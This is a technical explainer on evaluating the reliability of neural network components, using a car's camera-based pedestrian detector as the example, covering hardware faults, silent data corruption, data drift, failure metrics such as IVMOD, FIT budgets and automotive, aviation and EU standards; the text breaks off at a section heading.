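# Evaluating the reliability of neural components under hardware faults and data drift in safety-critical systems

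## How hardware faults and changed data make a neural component fail

A learning-enabled component is a part of a larger system that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules an engineer wrote. It is usually a neural network, which computes its outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the constants in these calculations, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples. Cars, aircraft, medical devices and robots now contain such components. Lin and Lee (2025) note in *Monitor and Recover* that a network's errors can compound once it is part of a machine that acts on the physical world.

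A neural network that passed its tests can still fail later if the chip running it computes a wrong value or if the input data no longer resembles the training data. In either case, the network can give a wrong answer with high confidence and without triggering an alarm.

The example used throughout is a car with a forward-facing camera that captures many images a second. Each image is a grid of numbers. A neural network turns the grid into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network runs on an embedded accelerator, a small chip built for neural network arithmetic. Software discards the boxes whose score falls below a threshold and passes the rest to the part of the car that decides whether to brake.

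Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, describe a commercial chip of this type. It has an array of multiply-and-add units, a block that decodes the weights, a controller that steers the flow of data, and buffers for intermediate results. A fault can land in any of them. (The U55 does not support the usual object-detection networks, so it illustrates the kind of chip and not the exact one in the example.)

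### From fault to failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the actual or presumed cause of an error. A fault can lie dormant for years, producing no error, until some input or condition makes it active.

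In the pedestrian detector, a hardware fault can be a neutron striking a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit, inside the accelerator. The resulting wrong bit is an error, which makes a product wrong, then a sum, then perhaps a whole region of the network's intermediate results. The error becomes a failure when it causes the detector to drop the box around a real pedestrian from its list.

The chain repeats one level up. The missing box is an external fault for the braking software, and it may or may not cause the car to fail. If the box returns in the next frame, the car may well brake in time. A failure rate is therefore meaningful only if it is clear where failures are counted, such as at the output of the neural component or in the behavior of the whole car.

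Papers also define "error" differently. *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on keeping large language model training running through hardware problems, uses the word only when a fault has reached the software. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) calls the wrong bit itself a hardware error, and uses "architectural error" when the state visible to software is wrong. Hardware errors can far outnumber architectural errors, because many wrong bits never affect that state.

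Changed data fit the same chain, though less obviously, because nothing has broken. Suppose training left the network with a rule that treats people in rain capes as background. This defect is a dormant fault that was present when the car left the factory, and the first rainy morning activates it. The error is a set of wrong intermediate values and scores, and the failure is again a missing box. The same healthy system will give the same wrong answer every time it processes that image, whereas a failure caused by a neutron usually will not repeat, which makes it much harder to investigate.

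### Kinds of hardware fault, and what becomes of them

Transient faults are momentary. Vavelidou and colleagues trace them to energetic particles, such as neutrons from cosmic rays or alpha particles from the chip's packaging, which release electric charge in the silicon. Enough charge in the wrong place flips a stored bit, causing a soft error that leaves the circuit undamaged. Tyagi and colleagues add dips in the supply voltage as a cause. They also describe how a particle can hit a gate that stores nothing and produce a brief voltage glitch, which matters only if a flip-flop captures it.

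The effects of a transient fault can last much longer than its cause. A flipped bit in an intermediate result is gone by the next frame, but one in a stored weight stays until something rewrites the weight. If the software loads the weights only when the car starts, the network processes every remaining frame of the journey with the corrupted value.

Permanent faults are lasting flaws that come from manufacturing defects, wear, or design mistakes. Engineers often model them as a signal stuck at 0 or 1. A permanent fault can produce a wrong answer on one run and a correct answer on the next, even with the same inputs. Vavelidou and colleagues simulated a simple processor in which the control signal that marks an operand as ready was stuck at 1, then ran the same multiplication twice in a row on the same inputs. The first run went ahead before the operand had arrived and used zero in its place.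 By the second run the operand had arrived, so the answer was correct.

Intermittent faults come and go. *Robust AI*, a textbook chapter on machine-learning systems, attributes them to unstable conditions such as loose connections and ageing parts. Some manufacturing defects also cause intermittent faults. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that a defective chip may corrupt a program on one run and not on the next, because its internal state, voltage and temperature have changed. They estimate that about one chip in a thousand in Google's data centres can silently corrupt results despite passing its factory tests. The share may be different among automotive chips, but a fault that depends on temperature can occur when a car is on the road and not when it is in the workshop.

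An active fault of any kind ends in one of three ways. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022), which reports tests of detection networks on graphics processors in a neutron beam, defines them as follows.

- **Masked.** The fault has no effect on the output. Perhaps the program never uses the corrupted value, or multiplies it by zero. Neural networks offer many such chances: a common step between layers replaces every negative number with zero, so an error that turns −2 into −2,000 disappears there.
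- **Detected unrecoverable error (DUE).** The program stops or the whole system crashes. A memory code that can correct one wrong bit per word, but only detect two, leads here when two bits flip together.
- **Silent data corruption (SDC).** The program finishes normally, the output is wrong, and no error signal reports it.

The rest of the car can react to a DUE in the pedestrian detector, for example by warning the driver, but it can't react to an SDC because nothing signals the error. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues divide SDCs into tolerable ones, where the numbers from the network's last layer change but the detections stay the same (for example, a confidence score drops from 0.93 to 0.91), and critical ones, where the detections change (for example, a pedestrian is no longer detected). Tyagi and colleagues, working with image classifiers, count an SDC only when the top label changes.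 The two papers' SDC rates therefore measure different things and have to be adjusted before they are compared.

### One flipped bit, worked through

How much damage a wrong bit does depends heavily on which bit it is. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits that form a whole number *e*, and 23 mantissa bits that form a whole number *m*. For ordinary values of *e*, from 1 to 254, the number is

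(−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

The exponent sets a number's scale as a power of two, and the mantissa sets its precise value at that scale. The number 0.5, which is 2^(−1), has a sign bit of 0, an *e* of 126 (01111110 in binary), and a mantissa of all zeros. Suppose a weight in the pedestrian detector has this value and exactly one of its bits flips.

| Bit that flips | Exponent bits afterwards | New value |
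|---|---|---|
| Sign | 01111110 | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 11111110 | 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38 |
| Second exponent bit | 00111110 | 2^(−65), about 2.7 × 10^(−20) |
| Lowest exponent bit | 01111111 | 1.0 |
| Top mantissa bit | 01111110 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 01111110 | about 0.50000006 |

The last of these changes is far too small to matter to a detector. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the weight by 2^128, so any sum that includes the weight is then practically equal to that one term. Every number with a magnitude below 2 has a 0 in this bit, and most trained weights are small, so a flip there usually goes from 0 to 1 and makes the weight enormous. For the same reason, a permanent fault that holds the bit at 0 leaves a weight of 0.5 unchanged, while one that holds it at 1 multiplies the weight by 2^128.

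Experiments support the arithmetic. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) forced single bits of 32-bit weights to 0 or 1 in two networks, a handwritten-digit classifier and a small version of the object detector YOLO. For the detector, they called a fault unsafe if it changed the number of objects found, changed a label, or moved the top-ranked box by more than 5%. In one picture, the fault-free network found four objects and the faulty one found only two. In another, the faulty network reported a single sheep where there were several horses. All the unsafe faults were in exponent bits rather than the sign or mantissa.

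That last result seems to conflict with *Robust AI*, which uses the flip from 0.5 to −0.5 to illustrate how one bit can disrupt a large network. Both could be right, since a few weights may be much more sensitive than the rest, and Ruospo and colleagues tested only a random sample of faults, on only seven images for the detector. Their measurement is still better evidence of what a *typical* sign flip does than the illustration is.

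The example does not represent all hardware or all faults. Many embedded accelerators work with 8-bit integers, where a flip can move a weight by at most 128 steps of its scale, so the weight itself cannot reach a value near 10^38. Real faults also do not always affect only one bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults on a graphics processor and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors.

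### Three ways for the data to change

An input is written *x* and its correct label *y*. For the detector, the simplest choice is for *x* to be a small patch of the image and *y* the answer to "is this a pedestrian?". The training data has distribution p, and the data on the road has distribution q. Then p(x) is how often each kind of patch occurs in the training data, p(y) is how often the answer is yes, and p(y|x) is how likely a yes is for a patch that looks like *x*. Distribution shift is any difference between p and q, and data drift is shift that develops over time after deployment. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sorts shifts by what changes and what stays the same.

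**Covariate shift** means that q(x) differs from p(x) while q(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, suppose the developers collected their images on dry days and it is now snowing. Patches full of snowflakes, once rare, are now common, but the correct answer for any given patch is the same. A network that had learned p(y|x) perfectly would be unaffected, but real networks only approximate it, and mainly where the training set had many examples.

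**Label shift** (also "prior probability shift") means that q(y) differs from p(y) while the appearance of each class stays the same, q(x|y) = p(x|y). For example, pedestrians on a motorway look like pedestrians elsewhere, but there are far fewer of them. This change in frequency can make the network's confidence scores wrong. Suppose half the training patches showed pedestrians, and a certain blurry upright shape is nine times as common among pedestrian patches as among the others. The correct confidence for that shape in training was 0.9. If only one patch in a hundred shows a pedestrian on the motorway, Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 × 1/99, or a probability of about 0.08. The network still outputs 0.9, and the car may brake hard for a signpost. Outside a stadium after a match, where pedestrians are more common than in training, the same network's scores are too low.

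**Concept shift** means that q(y|x) differs from p(y|x), so the same patch now has a different correct label. In the textbook form, p(x) does not change. Such shifts arise where a class depends on somebody's frame of reference. For example, the people who labelled the training images may have classed electric scooter riders as vehicles, and the carmaker may later decide that the detector must treat them as pedestrians. The network then misclassifies every rider, even though the streets look the same as before.

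*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) observes that existing work deals mostly with covariate and label shift. On real roads, both can occur at once. Winter brings darkness and snow (covariate shift) and also fewer pedestrians (label shift). Any shift can lead to failure, but Lin and Lee stress that components often cope with data that differ from their training set, so a measured shift does not by itself show that the detector has got worse.

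### The dirty camera

Some causes of failure, mainly those affecting the camera, are hard to classify as either broken hardware or changed data. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt and scratches to driving images because mud, dust and road debris build up on the lens and gradually hide parts of the view. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) also lists slower processes, including ageing electronics and parts loosened by vibration.

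A scratched lens is a physical fault, but its effect reaches the network as an unfamiliar image, and the hardware carries out every later computation correctly. This is mostly covariate shift, though for some inputs the correct answer also changes, which is worse. In the training set, a smooth grey patch nearly always meant road or wall, whereas behind a muddy lens the same patch may contain a person. Retraining cannot recover a pedestrian whose light never reached the sensor.

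In tests for *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), a single water droplet larger than about 3 mm, placed over the pedestrian in the image, was enough to lower the ordinary camera image's score below the 80% the system required for a detection.

The evidence that ageing degrades cameras is weaker than the evidence for dirt. In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) cite earlier findings that camera optics can lose sharpness or drift out of calibration. But their initial tests, which used repeated heating and cooling to accelerate ageing in automotive cameras, showed no significant gradual loss of sharpness or calibration, and they turned to blockage, weather and faults in the image sensor. An evaluator with limited time should probably do the same. The larger danger is that nobody tests the camera at all, because the people who inject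 faults into the chip regard camera faults as a data problem, while the people who collect difficult images assume the lens works.

### Why no alarm need sound

Conventional diagnostics check for signs that a machine has stopped working properly. Memory codes detect flipped bits, watchdog timers detect hung programs, and duplicated processors detect disagreement between two copies of a calculation. Mitra and colleagues write that much large-scale computing assumes "fail stop" behavior, meaning that if the hardware errs, the software will promptly crash or hang. They say this assumption no longer holds.

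A hardware fault can corrupt the detector's output without causing a visible failure. Memory protection codes usually don't cover flip-flops and logic, where Tyagi and colleagues point out that soft errors do the most harm. The corrupted weight of 1.7 × 10^38 is also a valid floating-point number, so the hardware multiplies by it without reporting an error. If the sums then overflow, they can produce the special value "not a number" (NaN). Any test of whether NaN exceeds a threshold is false, so a corrupted score can remove a box just as a low score would. The program still finishes on time and returns a well-formed list, but with a pedestrian missing.

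Duplicated processors would catch many of these hardware errors, but they don't help with changed data, because both correctly compute the same wrong answer. Checks on image size and frame rate would likewise miss a dirty camera, which still sends images of the right size at the right rate. In *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, Aher (2026) considers twelve kinds of image degradation, from fog to a covered lens, and argues that the usual sensor checks react only once disagreement between sensors or a loss of accuracy is measurable.

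The confidence score is an unreliable substitute for an alarm because it comes from the same network and is meaningful only for data like the training data. Aher notes that a detector may stay highly confident on a degraded image, particularly when part of the object's appearance survives.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a camera-based pedestrian detector in 200 simulated drives. They required it to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead with a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 ordinary drives, it was 99% reliable. It broke the requirement in 31 of the 100 drives with rain, fog, low sun or partly hidden pedestrians, and the system gave no internal sign of trouble during any of these failures. In one of them, the car turned into a low sun and the detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row.

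Not all of the 31 cases were confident mistakes. In one, the score fell to 0.6 for three frames while a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian, and software monitoring the score could have detected the drop. In two others, the network misclassified the pedestrian as another object, such as a statue, with high confidence.

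## Defining failure and setting a target

Yang and Wang could count 31 violations in 100 difficult drives only because they had first defined a violation by a distance, a confidence score and a share of frames. If they had accepted confidence scores above 0.5 instead of 0.8, they would have counted the same number of violations or fewer in the same drives. An evaluator therefore has to define failure, and decide how many failures are acceptable, before running any test.

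### From a hazard to something countable

Engineers start with the whole car rather than its neural network. ISO 26262, the main international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, requires a hazard analysis and risk assessment. According to the summary in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), engineers rate each hazardous event by severity, exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the event could do harm) and controllability (how well the people involved could still prevent the harm). Together, the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and checking.

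The pedestrian detector contributes to at least two hazards. The car may fail to brake for a person, or it may brake hard when nobody is there, with a lorry close behind. For the first hazard, the engineers might set the goal that the car never hits a pedestrian it could have stopped for. They cannot count violations of that goal in a log of detector outputs, so they translate it into a condition on the car, such as keeping enough distance to stop before any pedestrian in its path. They then derive a requirement on the detector from that condition, such as reporting every pedestrian within 30 metres in at least nine frames out of ten. Each translation makes the failure easier to measure but adds an assumption about the brakes, the road surface or the software that tracks objects between frames.

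Salako and Muhammad show how to count trials and failures for a safety monitor that either allows a planned movement or intervenes. The monitor should intervene exactly when continuing would violate a safety condition that the engineers fixed beforehand. Each decision counts as one trial, however many camera images it uses.

Later recordings usually show whether the monitor was right to allow a movement, but they may not show whether it was right to intervene, because a safe outcome after braking does not prove that braking was necessary. An analyst then has to estimate what would have happened without braking, and the estimate depends on the simulation used.

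### Candidate criteria

The strictest criterion counts any changed output value as a failure. It is easy to automate because a program only has to compare a faulty run with a fault-free one, and it needs no labelled images. However, it also counts many harmless changes. *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* (Omland, Peng and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a fault that only flips the last bit of a 32-bit output, which most programs would not treat as a failure. The criterion is still useful as a filter, because a fault that leaves every output value unchanged needs no further analysis.

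Counting only changes in the top class removes most of this noise, but it treats all label changes alike, so relabelling a van as a lorry counts as much as relabelling a pedestrian as a statue. The criterion also suits detectors poorly, because a detector returns a list of objects whose length can change.

Lost accuracy is a net figure, so labels that a fault corrects offset labels that it makes wrong. Omland and colleagues measured it by running an image classifier on about 24,800 images for each simulated chip design, flipping one random bit per image, and recording the change in the percentage of images with a correct top label. If a fault makes 30 correct labels wrong and 20 wrong labels correct among 1,000 images, accuracy falls by one percentage point, although at least 50 labels have changed.

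A major advantage of accuracy is that it also works for changed data. To measure the effect of a hardware fault, the evaluator can compare the network's output with its output on the same image without the fault. A snowy street usually has no matching dry image taken at the same moment, so the evaluator has to compare the output with a label that a person has checked.

A violated safety distance is the failure criterion closest to actual harm, and the fault-injection tool DriveFI uses a criterion of this kind. This type of criterion reflects that a bounding box missing for one frame may make no difference when the car is moving slowly. But it requires a simulation or a test track, and the result holds for only one combination of speed, brakes and tracking software, so a weak detector can look safe because the simulated car happened to drive slowly. Evaluators will therefore usually also want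 a criterion at the detector's output, and the best candidates count the objects it misses and the objects it reports that aren't there.

### The IVMOD metric

The usual score for object detectors is average precision. To compute it, a program sorts the detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list, recording precision (the share of reported boxes that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve is the average precision for one class, and the overall score is the mean over all classes.

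Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) argue in *Hardware faults that matter* that average precision is a misleading measure of a detector's vulnerability to hardware faults. It pools the objects from all images, so 300 invented boxes in one image can lower the score as much as one invented box in each of 300 images. For a car processing 30 frames a second, the first case is one bad frame and the second is ten seconds of bad frames. Because boxes are ranked by confidence, even many invented boxes with low confidence barely affect the score, while a few with high confidence can lower it sharply. In one of their experiments, average precision fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although faults of the same type silently corrupted at most 4.2% of the images in any setup.

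Their alternative, the Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection (IVMOD), matches the detector's boxes to the real objects in each image. A match requires the same class and an overlap of at least 0.5, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IVMOD chooses the best set of matches for the whole image and ignores confidence. A box without a match counts as a false positive (FP), and a real object without a match counts as a false negative (FN). A box in the wrong place therefore adds one to both counts.

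The program does this for the fault-free run ("orig") and the faulty run ("corr"). Over N images:

IVMOD_SDC = (number of images where FP_corr ≠ FP_orig or FN_corr ≠ FN_orig, with no NaN or infinity) / N

IVMOD_DUE = (number of images where the fault produces a NaN or an infinity) / N

The following invented results are for six images with four real objects in each.

| Image | FP, FN without fault | FP, FN with fault | Counted as |
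|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 (same objects) | No change |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | SDC |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 41, 0 | SDC |
| 4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | SDC |
| 5 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 (a different object missed) | No change |
| 6 | 0, 0 | NaN in a layer | DUE |

IVMOD_SDC is 3/6, or 50%, and IVMOD_DUE is 1/6, or about 17%. Image 4 counts as corrupted even though the fault improved the result, a property that Qutub and colleagues acknowledge. Image 5 is more troubling because the fault-free detector missed a parked car, while the faulty one found the car but missed a pedestrian. The counts are equal, so the image does not count as corrupted. An evaluator can catch such cases by comparing which objects are missing as well as how many.

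Qutub and colleagues count every NaN or infinity as detected in the DUE formula because software can easily find such values. This holds only if the car's software checks for them. If it doesn't, the error stays silent and the image belongs in the SDC count.

IVMOD measures how often images are corrupted but not how severely, so Qutub and colleagues pair it with other measures. One is the number of false detections the fault adds, FP_corr − FP_orig, which is 40 in image 3. Another is the share of previously detected objects that the fault removes, which is one in four in image 2. They also measure how much of the image the false boxes cover, because a single large box can block more of the road than forty tiny ones.

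For permanent faults, they check whether a false detection persists, meaning that it covers roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 frames. At 30 frames a second, 15 frames last half a second, which they estimate is the critical time for reacting to a persistent false object.

#### Why missed and invented objects need separate counts

Missing a pedestrian and detecting one who isn't there lead to different hazards, with different severities and remedies. Requiring a second sensor to detect an object before the car brakes will remove many false detections, but it can add missed objects. The total number of errors could fall while the more dangerous kind became more common. The kind of error also depends on the detector design. In tests by Qutub and colleagues, faults caused mainly false detections in some detectors and almost only missed objects in another.

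Merging the counts also undermines reliability claims later derived from them. Salako and Muhammad use an example log of 50,000 decisions with two false positives and two false negatives. If the log recorded only "four failures", the assessor would have to guess the split. The two researchers show that even a deliberately cautious use of such a log can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

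The evaluator also has to decide how strictly to treat the class label. Qutub and colleagues allow compatible classes to be grouped, since a system may still act sensibly if it locates an object but doesn't identify it exactly. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may be acceptable for emergency braking, but mistaking a pedestrian for a statue isn't if the planner treats statues as stationary.

IVMOD measures only the effect of a fault. A detector that misses every person in a snowstorm, both with and without a bit flip, has an IVMOD of zero. Under data drift, the evaluator can keep the same matching rule and two counts, but has to compare the detections with the real objects instead of a fault-free run.

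### How the road-vehicle standards divide the causes

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, where an electronic system does not behave as designed. A stuck bit in the hardware accelerator is a clear example. Besides a hazard analysis, the standard requires evidence for individual software components, including written safety requirements, unit tests and integration tests.

A detector that misses people in rain capes when nothing has broken is performing insufficiently, but it has not malfunctioned in this sense. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers such insufficient performance, and data drift falls mostly under it. According to Salako and Muhammad, the standard calls for measures in design, verification and validation, and for activities once the vehicle is in use.

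*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers both causes for AI elements in vehicles. It adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions and ISO 21448 for insufficient performance, and adds a cause-and-effect model from which engineers derive safety requirements. Its scope includes three sources of risk: output insufficiencies, such as the pedestrian detector missing a person in snow; systematic errors, such as a conversion tool damaging the weights of every car in the same way; and random hardware errors, such as a bit flip in one car.

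ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. ISO 21448 applies only to functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover the hazard analysis, which is left to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. ISO has already marked this first edition for revision.

The dirty camera is still hard to classify. Mud on the lens is insufficient performance if the engineers regard mud as a normal road condition, and a malfunction if they regard the camera as having failed to deliver its specified image. Either choice is defensible, but it matters that the evaluator records the choice, so that one team is responsible for testing the camera.

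### Aviation and EU law in 2026

Aviation has no finished equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, at work since 2019, is preparing one as ARP6983 / ED-324. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026.

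The slides describe the seventh draft, so details may change. The draft covers only models that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards. It also excludes functions above design assurance level C (levels A and B), where a failure could have the gravest consequences for the aircraft. It separates the two causes of failure much as the car standards do. Faults in sensors, graphics processors and memory count as random hardware failures, while engineers judge the learned part by whether its performance meets set thresholds.

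The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will similarly accept no learned items at levels A or B initially, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer). EASA's guidance also asks applicants for performance tests on independent data that reflect operating conditions, and for "quantifiable generalization bounds", which are numerical limits on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. The US regulator, the FAA, has instead started from individual projects. Its early example is a small neural network, at the low level D, that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

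EASA's binding rules are also unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and closed comments in March 2026. As of September, it had not responded to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

The EU's AI Act is broader but less specific. Article 15, reproduced in its original wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, which covers bit flips in the hardware as well as snow in the environment. Providers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions for use. The article sets no numerical threshold and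 leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

The duties were due to apply in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The law firm summary Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

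- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and biometrics.
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI inside products covered by the safety laws in Section A of the Act's Annex I, a list that in the original Act includes medical devices.

Neither date makes Article 15 directly binding on the car in the example. The original Act places cars and aircraft in Section B of the same annex. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply directly to products in that section, and the rest must come through each sector's own laws. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to Section B as well. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Commission must write the relevant requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028. The corresponding route in aviation is EASA's rulemaking. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, describe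 it as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

### A hardware budget in FIT

For random hardware faults, an evaluator can compare a number with a target. The unit is FIT, failures per billion hours of operation. Suppose the accelerator suffers 1,000 FIT of raw errors, 5% of them silently alter the list of detected objects, and 10% of those alterations are dangerous:

1,000 FIT × 0.05 × 0.10 = 5 FIT

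In a fleet of one million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, a rate of 5 FIT would mean about 1.5 dangerous failures a year. All three inputs are illustrative.

The calculation has the same structure as the one in Omland and colleagues, who split the probability of failure into the chance that a program is exposed to a fault and the chance that it fails once exposed. A fault in a part of the chip that the detector never uses has an exposure of zero. The 5% depends on the failure criterion. If any changed output value counted as a failure, rather than only a missed or invented object, the 5% could be several times higher. The 10% would then have to be lower, because the cars and roads would be the same.

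The usual benchmark is 10 FIT, or 10^(−8) failures per hour, which Omland and colleagues cite as the automotive limit for "safety-critical functions". In ISO 26262, this is the ASIL D target for random hardware failures that violate a safety goal. It applies to the total across all hardware involved in that goal, not to each chip, and it does not cover software mistakes or poor performance in snow.

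The accelerator's 5 FIT does not show that the system meets its target, because the camera, the power supply, the braking computer and the brakes' own electronics have to share the remaining 5 FIT. If the engineers had assigned the accelerator 1 FIT, its rate would be five times its share, and they would need protection that stops 80% of the dangerous errors. Errors that the chip detects need a separate entry in the calculation. If another 3% of raw errors crash the detector, and one crash in a hundred ends dangerously because the driver takes over too late, that adds 0.3 FIT.

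An average can also hide which faults cause the danger. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 FIT are transient and 100 are permanent, and 5% of each alter the output. If only 2% of the transient alterations are dangerous, because most vanish in the next frame, but 82% of the permanent ones are, the dangerous failure rate is 0.9 + 4.1 = 5 FIT. The total is unchanged, but permanent faults now cause about four-fifths of the dangerous failures despite being a tenth of the raw errors. An evaluator who tested only transient faults would report only 0.9 FIT.

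### Why drift has no such budget

None of the standards and laws above sets a comparable figure for drift. ISO gives the clearest explanation in ISO/PAS 8800, which says that AI has too many applications, and is changing too fast, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low residual risk. This explanation applies to AI in vehicles generally, not just to drift. Instead of setting a common number, ISO expects each project to make its own argument that the risk is acceptable.

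The failure rate from drift can be estimated in the same way. Suppose a car spends 1% of its hours in falling snow, meets ten pedestrians an hour there, and fails to detect one in 10,000 of them for long enough to create a danger. That gives 0.01 × 10 × 0.0001 = 10^(−5) failures per hour, or 10,000 FIT, before allowing for radar or an attentive driver. This is a thousand times the ASIL D hardware target, which suggests that a team could spend years on bit flips while snow posed a larger risk.

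The factors are harder to estimate for drift than for hardware faults. A chip maker can measure a raw error rate in a particle beam and apply it, with corrections, to every car that uses the chip. But the share of hours in snow differs between Oslo and Lisbon and from one winter to the next. The miss rate holds only for snow like that in the test set, and drift means the data may stop resembling that set.

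Failures from data drift also cluster. Soft errors strike cars more or less independently, so an hourly rate describes a fleet well. But a snowstorm reaches thousands of cars on the same morning, and they all run the same network with the same weakness. A yearly average of 10,000 FIT could therefore come from eleven months with few failures and one with very many.

An evaluator can still set a target for changed data if the target names the conditions it covers. Salako and Muhammad tie their counts to an "operational slice", such as dry urban daytime driving through junctions with traffic lights at 10 to 15 metres per second with one version of the software. A requirement in this form might allow one missed pedestrian in 10,000 encounters in light snow below 50 km/h, and forbid automated driving in heavier snow. The target would apply only to that project and those conditions.

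## Choosing a realistic hardware fault model

The hardware budget in FIT assumed that 5% of raw errors silently alter the list of detected objects. An evaluator can measure that share by corrupting values inside the detector, but the result depends on the fault model, which is the stated assumption about which values a fault corrupts, how, and how often. The measured share can range from almost zero, if the test flips the lowest bit of one weight, to almost 100%, if it overwrites a whole layer with random numbers.

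The usual fault model flips one random bit in one value. It sensibly represents a particle upsetting a single memory cell, and it requires no knowledge of the chip's internal design, which manufacturers seldom publish. Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, accepts this model for memory but considers it unrealistic for the circuits that calculate results or schedule work. A wrong bit in the scheduler can alter thousands of parallel operations, whereas one in a register will probably corrupt one pixel of an intermediate image.

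### A GPU simulated gate by gate

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* provides the most detailed evidence about those circuits. A team mostly from NVIDIA simulated a data-centre graphics processor (GPU) used for machine learning, down to its individual logic gates. The simulations took over three million simulator hours, even though the team had cut the chip down to two streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do a GPU's calculations.

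The team first removed points in the logic that a program's inputs could not affect, which in one case left 1,507 of 6,925 candidates. For each run, they held one of the remaining points at 0 or 1 throughout to imitate a permanent fault. The simulated chip then ran one of 63 micro-benchmarks, small programs that each exercise one operation, such as addition or matrix multiplication, in one number format. The team counted a run as a hang if it took more than twice the normal time, and as a DUE if the chip raised an error. In all other runs, they compared the output memory bit by bit with that of a fault-free run and counted any difference as SDC.

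About 28,000 runs ended in a hang or a DUE and about 25,000 in SDC. The SDC runs contained roughly 600 million corrupted values.

| What the value became | Share of corrupted values |
|---|---|
| Zero | 50.68% |
| Another ordinary number, through flipped bits | 48.31% |
| NaN or infinity | 1.01% |

Zeros are so common because a fault in the control logic often stops a calculation, and the output memory keeps the zeros it held at the start. If a detector reuses its memory from frame to frame, a skipped calculation might instead leave numbers from the previous frame, and the detector could report a pedestrian in a position they have since left. An evaluator may want to test both cases.

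The percentages are shares of wrong values, not of faults. An average SDC run had about 24,000 wrong values, so a few faults that blanked large areas could account for more of the total than many faults that each damaged a handful of values. The team concludes that software checks for NaN and infinity may catch only a small subset of SDCs, but one NaN among thousands of wrong values is enough to raise an alarm, so such checks could catch well over 1% of faulty runs.

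The team gives two explanations for the rarity of NaN and infinity. The first is that all the exponent bits have to be 1, and most numbers are several flips away from that. The distance depends on the number, though. The exponent bits of 1.0 are 01111111, so flipping only the top one gives infinity. The second explanation is that the circuits that handle exponents are simpler than those that handle mantissas and corrupt their bits less often. This seems more important for a detector, because many of its values are near 1 or below.

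Single-bit flips never accounted for more than 40% of the values that became another ordinary number. The rest had several wrong bits, and higher bits flipped less often than lower ones. A test that flips one of a number's 32 bits, each with equal probability, hits the exponent a quarter of the time. Ruospo and colleagues found all their unsafe faults in exponent bits, so such a test can exaggerate how often a fault produces an enormous value. It also misses the damage from several smaller errors at once.

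#### Why the errors form a regular pattern

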